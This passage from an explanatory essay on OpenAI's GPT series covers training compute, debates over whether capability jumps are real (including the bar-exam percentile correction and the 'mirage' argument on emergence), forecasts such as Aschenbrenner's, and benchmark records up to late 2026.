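In its explanation for GPT-5, Epoch AI says that until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, but it raised the total by only about 2 percent. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million.

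Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, though it could have done so in principle. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires many experiments and a supply of suitable problems, and both take months to prepare. Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This is an outside reconstruction, not OpenAI's account, but it fits the sequence of releases.

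Savings of this kind run out. Epoch cites an estimate that developers increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and each further increase would add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. There seems to be no public figure for GPT-6's training compute to check this forecast against.

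The information developers do disclose is often hard to use. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic contacted him with a correction. As Simon Willison's Weblog quotes Mollick, the company said the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. The quoted correction sets an upper limit on the model's compute but gives no total, and it does not specify whether the count includes post-training or the compute other models used to generate training text.

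Although the final runs were smaller, developers did not need less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute, counting research, training and service to customers, at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. New data centers will allow more and bigger experiments. Lee expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027.

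Developers find better methods through those experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has described how many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI. Developers can find out which ones still work at large scale only by running large tests. Progress on Epoch's combined index of test results rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, as Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports, even though most leading models' final training runs were growing slowly. Better methods may explain much of that acceleration, but the compute developers used to find them is not counted in any model's training total.

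## Capability jumps: sudden progress or steady progress seen at intervals

People who call GPT-4 a jump over GPT-3 may mean different things. The simplest meaning of a capability jump is a large difference in what two successive released models can do. Some researchers mean that, within one family of similar models, a score stays near zero as the models grow and then climbs steeply at a certain scale. Others mean an ability that nobody predicted. These don't always occur together. A company that released nothing for ten years would produce a large jump between models even if its research had advanced at a constant rate, and an ability that improves slowly can still surprise people who never thought to test for it.

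### Scores from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The best-known measure of progress across the series is MMLU, a test of 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice exams (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. People hired online who had no special training scored 34.5 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90 percent.

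GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Newer models all score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

GPT-2's published score of 32.4 percent is not comparable with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, on question-answering data, but gave GPT-3 at most five solved examples. Fine-tuning raised scores considerably on this test. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9 percent and beat GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, without fine-tuning, scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent. GPT-2 would probably have scored about the same without its extra training, so comparing its 32.4 percent with GPT-3's 43.9 percent understates the improvement.

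For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI published scores on several other tests:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K, school mathematics problems | 57.1 | 92.0 | 34.9 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 48.1 | 67.0 | 18.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 16.8 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 86.4 | 16.4 |
| HellaSwag, everyday events | 85.5 | 95.3 | 9.8 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6 | 87.5 | 5.9 |

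The largest gain, on GSM-8K, is the least trustworthy, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training text. Points can also understate progress near the top of a scale. On HellaSwag, GPT-4 made only a third as many errors as GPT-3.5, though the gain in points looks modest.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on some exams written for people, but no better on others. On Advanced Placement Calculus BC, GPT-3.5 got 1 out of 5, the lowest possible grade, and GPT-4 got a 4. Both got 4 out of 6 on the writing part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high school students, GPT-4 scored 30 points out of 150, slightly below GPT-3.5's 36.

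### The bar exam headline

The reported rise from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam was the largest on any of these exams, and it got the most publicity. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the 90th-percentile figure. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its estimate. The figure fits a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

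February is a flattering comparison, because most of the people who take the exam then are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates took it. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score, 298 out of 400, with other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-4 percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|---|
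| OpenAI's estimate | about 10th | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0 | 45th | 15th |

The last two rows are calculated from published averages and pass rates, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's abstract gives GPT-4's percentile among those who passed as the 48th instead of the 45th.

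Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam and got almost exactly the original result, 75.6 percent correct against 75.7. The essay scores are more doubtful. The lawyers who graded them used sample answers instead of the official scoring guide, had not reported any training as bar examiners, and at first knew which essays were GPT-4's. The researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

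The correction lowers GPT-4's rank far more than it reduces the size of the jump. GPT-3.5 also ranks lower against a stronger comparison group, so the rise among first-time candidates is still 60 percentile points, down from 80. The claim that GPT-4 did better than nine in ten future lawyers was wrong, but saying that the models rose from the very bottom to above average seems about right, if the essay grades are roughly correct.

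Percentiles also exaggerate progress through the middle of a group, where most people's scores are. By Martínez's estimates, a first-time candidate who improves from 270 to 300 points moves from the 31st percentile to the 64th, while one who improves from 340 to 370 moves only from the 93rd to the 99th. GPT-4's gain took it through the middle. Three months before GPT-4's release, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had reported that GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions and trailed human candidates by about 17 percent on average. Anyone who had read that would have been less surprised when GPT-4 passed.

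### How release dates make jumps

MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Adding other developers' models breaks that rise into smaller steps:

| Model | Announced | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned version of PaLM | October 2022 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4 |

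Google and DeepMind kept their intermediate models, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, private, so hardly anyone outside the companies could try them. OpenAI sold access to its own, but they drew little notice. In March 2022 it gave developers text-davinci-002, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. That name was not yet public, so users took the model for another version of GPT-3.

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it. GPT-4 had therefore existed for three months when ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, came out that November. The public saw GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than four months apart and could easily have concluded that AI was improving at that speed.

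Some people had used GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on the day of GPT-4's launch that its Bing chatbot, which had opened to testers in February, was already running on it. Before then, at least one person who had wondered whether Bing was using GPT-4 thought it was not a big enough leap.

Release timing does not explain all of the suddenness, though. OpenAI measured GPT-4's MMLU score on the version without post-training, so it probably had a model capable of about 86 percent in August 2022, when the best published scores were around 70. GPT-4 looks like a sharper advance when dated by the end of its training than it does in the table. Its training compute had also jumped, to about eight times PaLM's on the usual estimate.

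### Sharp rises within the GPT-3 family

The eight versions of GPT-3 show the effect of scale more cleanly than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 does. Brown and colleagues tested them on arithmetic, giving each model solved examples first and counting only exact answers as correct.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80% |
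| Three-digit subtraction | below 10% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition | below 10% | about 25% |
| Two-digit multiplication | below 10% | 29% |

Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the three-digit additions right. The largest model had not simply memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

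Other abilities of the same models improved more steadily. Scores for unscrambling words mostly rose smoothly with size. Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from 76 percent for the smallest model's articles to 55 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model's and 52 percent for the largest model's.

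Of the four versions of GPT-3 tested on MMLU, only the largest scored above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues listed the smaller three as having 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, compared scores on other tests and found that the smaller versions OpenAI sold performed like models with about 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. If these estimates are right for the versions tested on MMLU, the jump in scores spans a 26-fold increase in size, more than the listed sizes imply, with no model tested in between.

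*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of cases like these. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Three-digit arithmetic emerged at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in the GPT-3 family and at about 10²³ in LaMDA, a family of Google models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only above about 10²³ FLOP.

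The most striking example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

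Wei and colleagues did not claim that such thresholds are fixed. Better training text can lower them, and other researchers soon got smaller models to follow instructions, an ability that had seemed to require about 100 billion parameters.

### The argument that the scoring creates the jump

The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model's loss falls smoothly as it grows, so that its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as well. If an answer is L tokens long and counts only when every token is right, then, treating errors as independent:

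chance of a correct answer ≈ (chance of a correct token)^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Tokens correct | Ten-token answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model that improves from 80 to 95 percent accuracy per token goes from answering correctly about one time in ten to six times in ten. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a 100-question test, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

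Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting the tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer. The sharp rises became smooth. When they used the original all-or-nothing scoring with a larger test, the small models did better than chance.

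They also examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose by changing the scoring. A small image-recognition network improves steadily at reading handwritten digits, but it seems to acquire the skill suddenly if it gets credit only for reading a whole group of digits correctly.

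The argument explains part of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8 percent means it got about 43 percent of digits right, since 0.43³ is about 0.08. The 175-billion-parameter model's score of 80 percent means about 93 percent of digits. The models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1 percent, which means less than 22 percent of digits. Accuracy per digit rises much more steadily than accuracy per answer, but the last step is still large. Without a model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, nobody can tell whether the improvement came gradually or all at once.

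The press presented the result as reassuring. Schaeffer suggested in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that some claimed cases appear to be mirages and that large models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

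### Evidence for real thresholds

Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks was improving in models whose scores were still flat, which supports Schaeffer's account. But they pointed out that many emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the model picks one letter and does not have to get a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring can also hide a rising probability for the right option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives each option, the jumps disappeared.

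Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM-8K and two Chinese tests of the same kinds), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices.

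The Brier score did improve before that point, but the models may not have learned anything about the questions. The score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, though both are only guessing. Smooth improvement in the Brier score is therefore weaker evidence of smooth learning than it seems.

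Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve once the loss fell below 2.2, and then rose gradually. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a smaller model trained on more text could also reach that point. The 2.2 figure is specific to their text and tokenizer and does not apply directly to GPT-3 or GPT-4.

Other evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, however its answers are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These results are good evidence that real thresholds can exist, but much weaker evidence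 that GPT-3's arithmetic was an example.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds chance to the explanation. In its experiments, the same small model was trained on addition many times, with only the random starting point changed. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one result from such a distribution, and could mistake good luck for the effect of scale.

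Researchers also disagree about what the models had acquired. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. On this view, larger models got better at using solved examples, and this single improvement looked like many separate abilities.

Researchers have not settled whether capability jumps are really sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats abrupt improvements as real and hard to predict from smaller models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* still described their suddenness as contested in October 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under changes to the scoring, the choice of questions and the prompt, and if someone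 can identify the mechanism inside the model. By that standard, the case that GPT-3's arithmetic was emergent is incomplete.

An early OpenAI experiment suggests that the two sides may often be describing the same thing. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that when researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as size increased. The smallest models gave almost no probability to either correct answer, larger ones favored George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

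### Surprises and what they mean for a regulator

GPT-4 surprised even researchers who studied such models. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on an early version of the model. They argued that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at about human level. Much of their evidence consisted of striking examples. In one, they asked a version that could not process images to draw a unicorn by writing code. They repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved.

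Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that outsiders could not examine GPT-4's training data to check whether it contained similar problems. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. The paper is decent evidence that GPT-4 exceeded some experts' expectations, but it cannot show whether the abilities arrived suddenly, because the researchers did not track them across a series of increasingly large models.

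Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had already explained, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), how a model could be both predictable and surprising. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a particular ability to the weather on one day. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, of which any one task is a tiny part. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 as a model learns to add. The average loss falls by only 0.00003, too little to notice on a chart. OpenAI could therefore forecast GPT-4's loss accurately without knowing everything the model would be able to do.

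Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination creates a problem for safety. Predictable loss makes a larger model a less risky investment, so companies build it. But neither companies nor regulators can use the same forecast to tell whether the model will be able to do something harmful that smaller models could not. Tests on smaller models are not enough either, so someone has to test the large one.

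Even those tests can miss things, because users can ask a language model for anything. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities through a product meant for one purpose. A regulator who approves a model for a narrow use may therefore also be giving users access to its other abilities.

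Schaeffer's argument gives regulators a practical way to reduce surprises. Tests that give partial credit and include many questions can detect progress while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero. But for some dangers, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and all of them must work, a model that improves from 80 to 95 percent per step goes from succeeding occasionally to succeeding more often than not. Tracking the steady improvement per step could provide a warning, but the people attacked would still face a real increase in risk.

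Release timing also makes progress harder to track. A regulator who relied on public releases would have learned only in March 2023 what GPT-4 could do, about seven months after OpenAI finished the model's main training.

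## Forecasting the next model from the GPT series

Anyone who had watched GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 appear could make a simple forecast of GPT-5:

1. Each version took about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before.
2. Each was more capable in a way that people noticed without a benchmark.
3. Compute and the other inputs will keep growing.
4. So another jump of about the same size will follow.

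Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the fullest version of this argument in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner added up the growth in effective compute, counted in factors of ten. He took his figures for raw training compute from Epoch AI, which estimated about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

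| Factors of ten | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The total leaves out what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Examples are post-training, step-by-step reasoning, tools such as a web browser, and the capacity to process longer texts. He thought these gains were about as large as those the total includes, but he could not express them as an equivalent amount of compute.

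Aschenbrenner used school ages to describe the size of the jump. GPT-2's abilities would be impressive for a preschooler, GPT-3's for an elementary school pupil and GPT-4's for a smart high school student. If five more factors of ten produced an equal jump, the resulting model would probably outperform people with doctorates in their own fields.

The forecast range is very wide, from three factors of ten (a thousandfold increase) to six (a millionfold). Aschenbrenner admitted that progress could stall, though readers tended to remember the date better than this caveat.

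### Weak points and replies

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected two months later that the essay rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. One is that the GPT series shows a trend at all. Three models give only two steps, and they differ, with compute growing 80- to 160-fold in 15 months and then about 67-fold in 34 months. Aschenbrenner accepted that the first step was unusual, because OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to filling a whole data center. But he argued that the trend doesn't depend on OpenAI, since the compute behind leading AI systems of all kinds had grown about threefold a year for a decade and a half. This is a good answer about compute, but it is much weaker evidence on whether equal increases in compute bring equal gains in ability.

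Aschenbrenner compared GPT models to students of different ages, a comparison he called highly imperfect. GPT-2 could write a paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, yet it had trouble counting to five. School ages also have no unit of ability, so nobody can measure whether a high school student is as far from an expert as a preschooler is from a high school student.

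*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from Redwood Research, proposed a better unit, the standard deviation of human exam scores. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. That is a gain of roughly two-thirds to one standard deviation per factor of ten, so Aschenbrenner's five factors of ten would be worth between 3.3 and 5 standard deviations. The forecast is still very loose, because a person 3.3 standard deviations above the average is about one in 2,000, while a person 5 above it is about one in 3.5 million. It also relies mainly on a single pair of models, and Redwood itself called the method "messy".

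The claim that ability rises with effective compute is also hard to disprove unless someone estimates the gains from better algorithms separately, in advance. Researchers infer these gains from how well models perform, so if a new model is surprisingly good, they can conclude that its effective compute was higher than they had thought.

Text looked like the scarcest training input in 2024. By Chinchilla's proportions, 100 times the compute requires ten times the text, or 130 trillion tokens if GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion, as a leak suggested. Aschenbrenner noted that Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, shrinks to about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication, and that Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but the benefit disappears after about 16 passes.

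Aschenbrenner expected developers to get around this by having models practice. He cited AlphaGo as a precedent, which started by imitating human games of Go and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He also suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a language model to plan and correct its errors over a long chain of reasoning. Three months later, OpenAI introduced o1, which does roughly that. This was probably the best prediction in the chapter, and it was not based on the size of the training run.

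Power is a more physical limit, but a single training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's looks feasible if a company is determined enough. On GPT-4's chips and schedule, such a run would take 2.5 million chips. At about 400 watts each, they would draw a gigawatt before cooling, as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and by the end of 2027 the Microsoft site that Lee described should be able to finish the run in about two weeks.

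The money has been available so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is a ninetyfold increase in about three years, although the spending covered experiments and serving customers as well as training runs.

The supply of chips may limit training runs more than developers' willingness to buy them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing 4 to 5 times a year. A developer can keep up that pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or devoting a larger share of its own to a single run, and neither can continue for very long.

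Finally, OpenAI decides what to call its models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it as GPT-5, people would have judged the fifth generation by that model, in February 2025. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were outside the GPT numbering. The argument still holds if the forecaster predicts from compute or dates instead of version numbers, but the forecast is then no longer about "the next GPT".

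### A forecast of GPT-4

One forecaster published detailed predictions of GPT-4 online in early 2023, shortly before its release. The forecaster first calculated the training compute from estimates of OpenAI's chips and training time, then used DeepMind's Chinchilla research to choose a sensible split of that compute between parameters and text. The Chinchilla formula gave a predicted loss of 1.87 for that split. To predict GPT-4's MMLU score, the forecaster drew a straight line through the calculated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models and extended it to the new loss.

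| | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 to 15,000 | 25,000 (leaked) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimated) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion, of which 280 billion active (leaked) |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 13 trillion (leaked) |
| MMLU score | 78.9 | 86.4 (published) |

Every central estimate in the table was too low. The forecaster gave even odds that the compute would fall between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the usual estimate for GPT-4 is more than twice the top of that range. The main mistake was underestimating the number of chips. The forecaster also assumed that each chip would run at about half its peak speed, which was too high and so offset part of the error.

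The method did rather well when given the leaked figures for active parameters and tokens. The same formula then gives a loss of 1.83, and the same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 88, close to the actual 86.4. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the line rests on five models, the leak may be wrong, and a test score can't follow a straight line past 100. But the larger error was clearly in guessing how much OpenAI would spend.

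The forecaster was less successful at predicting how impressive GPT-4 would seem. They calculated that the loss had fallen from 2.58 for GPT-2 to 2.00 for GPT-3, and would fall only to 1.87 for GPT-4. They therefore thought GPT-4 was unlikely to improve on GPT-3 as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, unless new abilities appeared unexpectedly. Using the leaked figures hardly changes that comparison, yet many people were more shocked by GPT-4 than by GPT-3.

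### The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index helps to explain why people found the next two numbered models underwhelming. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them. As Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch pins it down by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a model's score is informative only in comparison with another's. Epoch AI gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

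| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored more than 11 points higher than GPT-4, the best result so far for a model without reasoning training. But o1, released two months earlier, scored five points higher than GPT-4.5. The new model looked like a solid improvement to people who judged it as GPT-4's successor, but those already using o1 saw a large model that did worse than o1 on many problems.

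OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 amid much higher expectations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the model a "major upgrade" and "very A.G.I.-like". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from launch day, described it as closer to an incremental update, though one that testers found pretty impressive. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found the model about level with Google's and xAI's best models on difficult science questions and no better than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its improvement on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was in line with the trend.

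The launch also went badly. GPT-5 was a family of models behind a router that chose between fast answers and slower reasoning. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI made it the only option in ChatGPT without notice, the router failed immediately, and the company had to restore older models for paying users. The router's failure therefore partly shaped some users' first impressions of GPT-5.

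Commentators took the disappointment as a sign that AI progress had stalled. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributed it to expectations instead, and the index supports that reading. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher than o3, which was less than four months old, but 24 points higher than GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds a related reason. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the models that have led since have stayed on top for a median of seven weeks. When the lead changes that often, a new model has little time to pull far ahead of the previous best.

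Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, which is the comparison the extrapolation argument depends on. Few tests cover all three models, because the ones GPT-3 could attempt were too easy by 2025, so Epoch used different benchmarks for each step. It found large improvements at both steps. This is weak evidence, because Epoch deliberately chose well-known tests on which the earlier model had struggled, where there was most room to improve.

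A better comparison uses time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The first increase took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and slightly faster after it. GPT-5 brought nearly the expected increase at about the expected time, with far less than a hundred times the compute.

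### The record up to late 2026

Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training had improved by about 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Epoch's trend from September would have put the best model at about 168 by then, with a 90 percent interval whose upper end equaled the record.

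Fable 5.2 appears to be as far ahead of GPT-5 on Epoch's ECI as GPT-5 was of GPT-4, and the second 24-point gain took 15 months instead of 29. The scores are not perfectly comparable because Epoch had just changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises a concern about how the new method handles perfect scores. A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's ability, so the statistician has to treat it as slightly less than perfect, and that choice affects the results, especially for the strongest models. The method may account for a point or two of Fable 5.2's record score, but it is unlikely to explain the whole advance.

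Benchmarks also leave out much of what an employee does. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Aschenbrenner had predicted something like a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, so that part of the forecast still has about a year to come true.

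Most other forecasters did worse because they expected less progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, though not by much. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

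Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for solving one of seven famous mathematical problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters were right about the economy, expecting no large effect on output or employment yet.

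Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On the S-shaped curve that many benchmarks follow, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large an advance as going from 10 to 20, but it looks negligible. In both cases he trusted the trend too little, which counts in favor of extrapolation. However, progress kept up or accelerated throughout the period, and extrapolation would do worse in a test that included a real slowdown.

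Training compute did not keep rising a hundredfold with each version, as the argument had assumed. On that pattern GPT-5 would have used a hundred times GPT-4's compute, but neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 came close, though a later model may well reach that level. Capability did keep rising, and since late 2024 it has risen faster than before. Extending the trend in time horizons by date would have come close to predicting GPT-5's capability, whereas a forecast based only on its training compute would have predicted a small step.

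## How the public met each model

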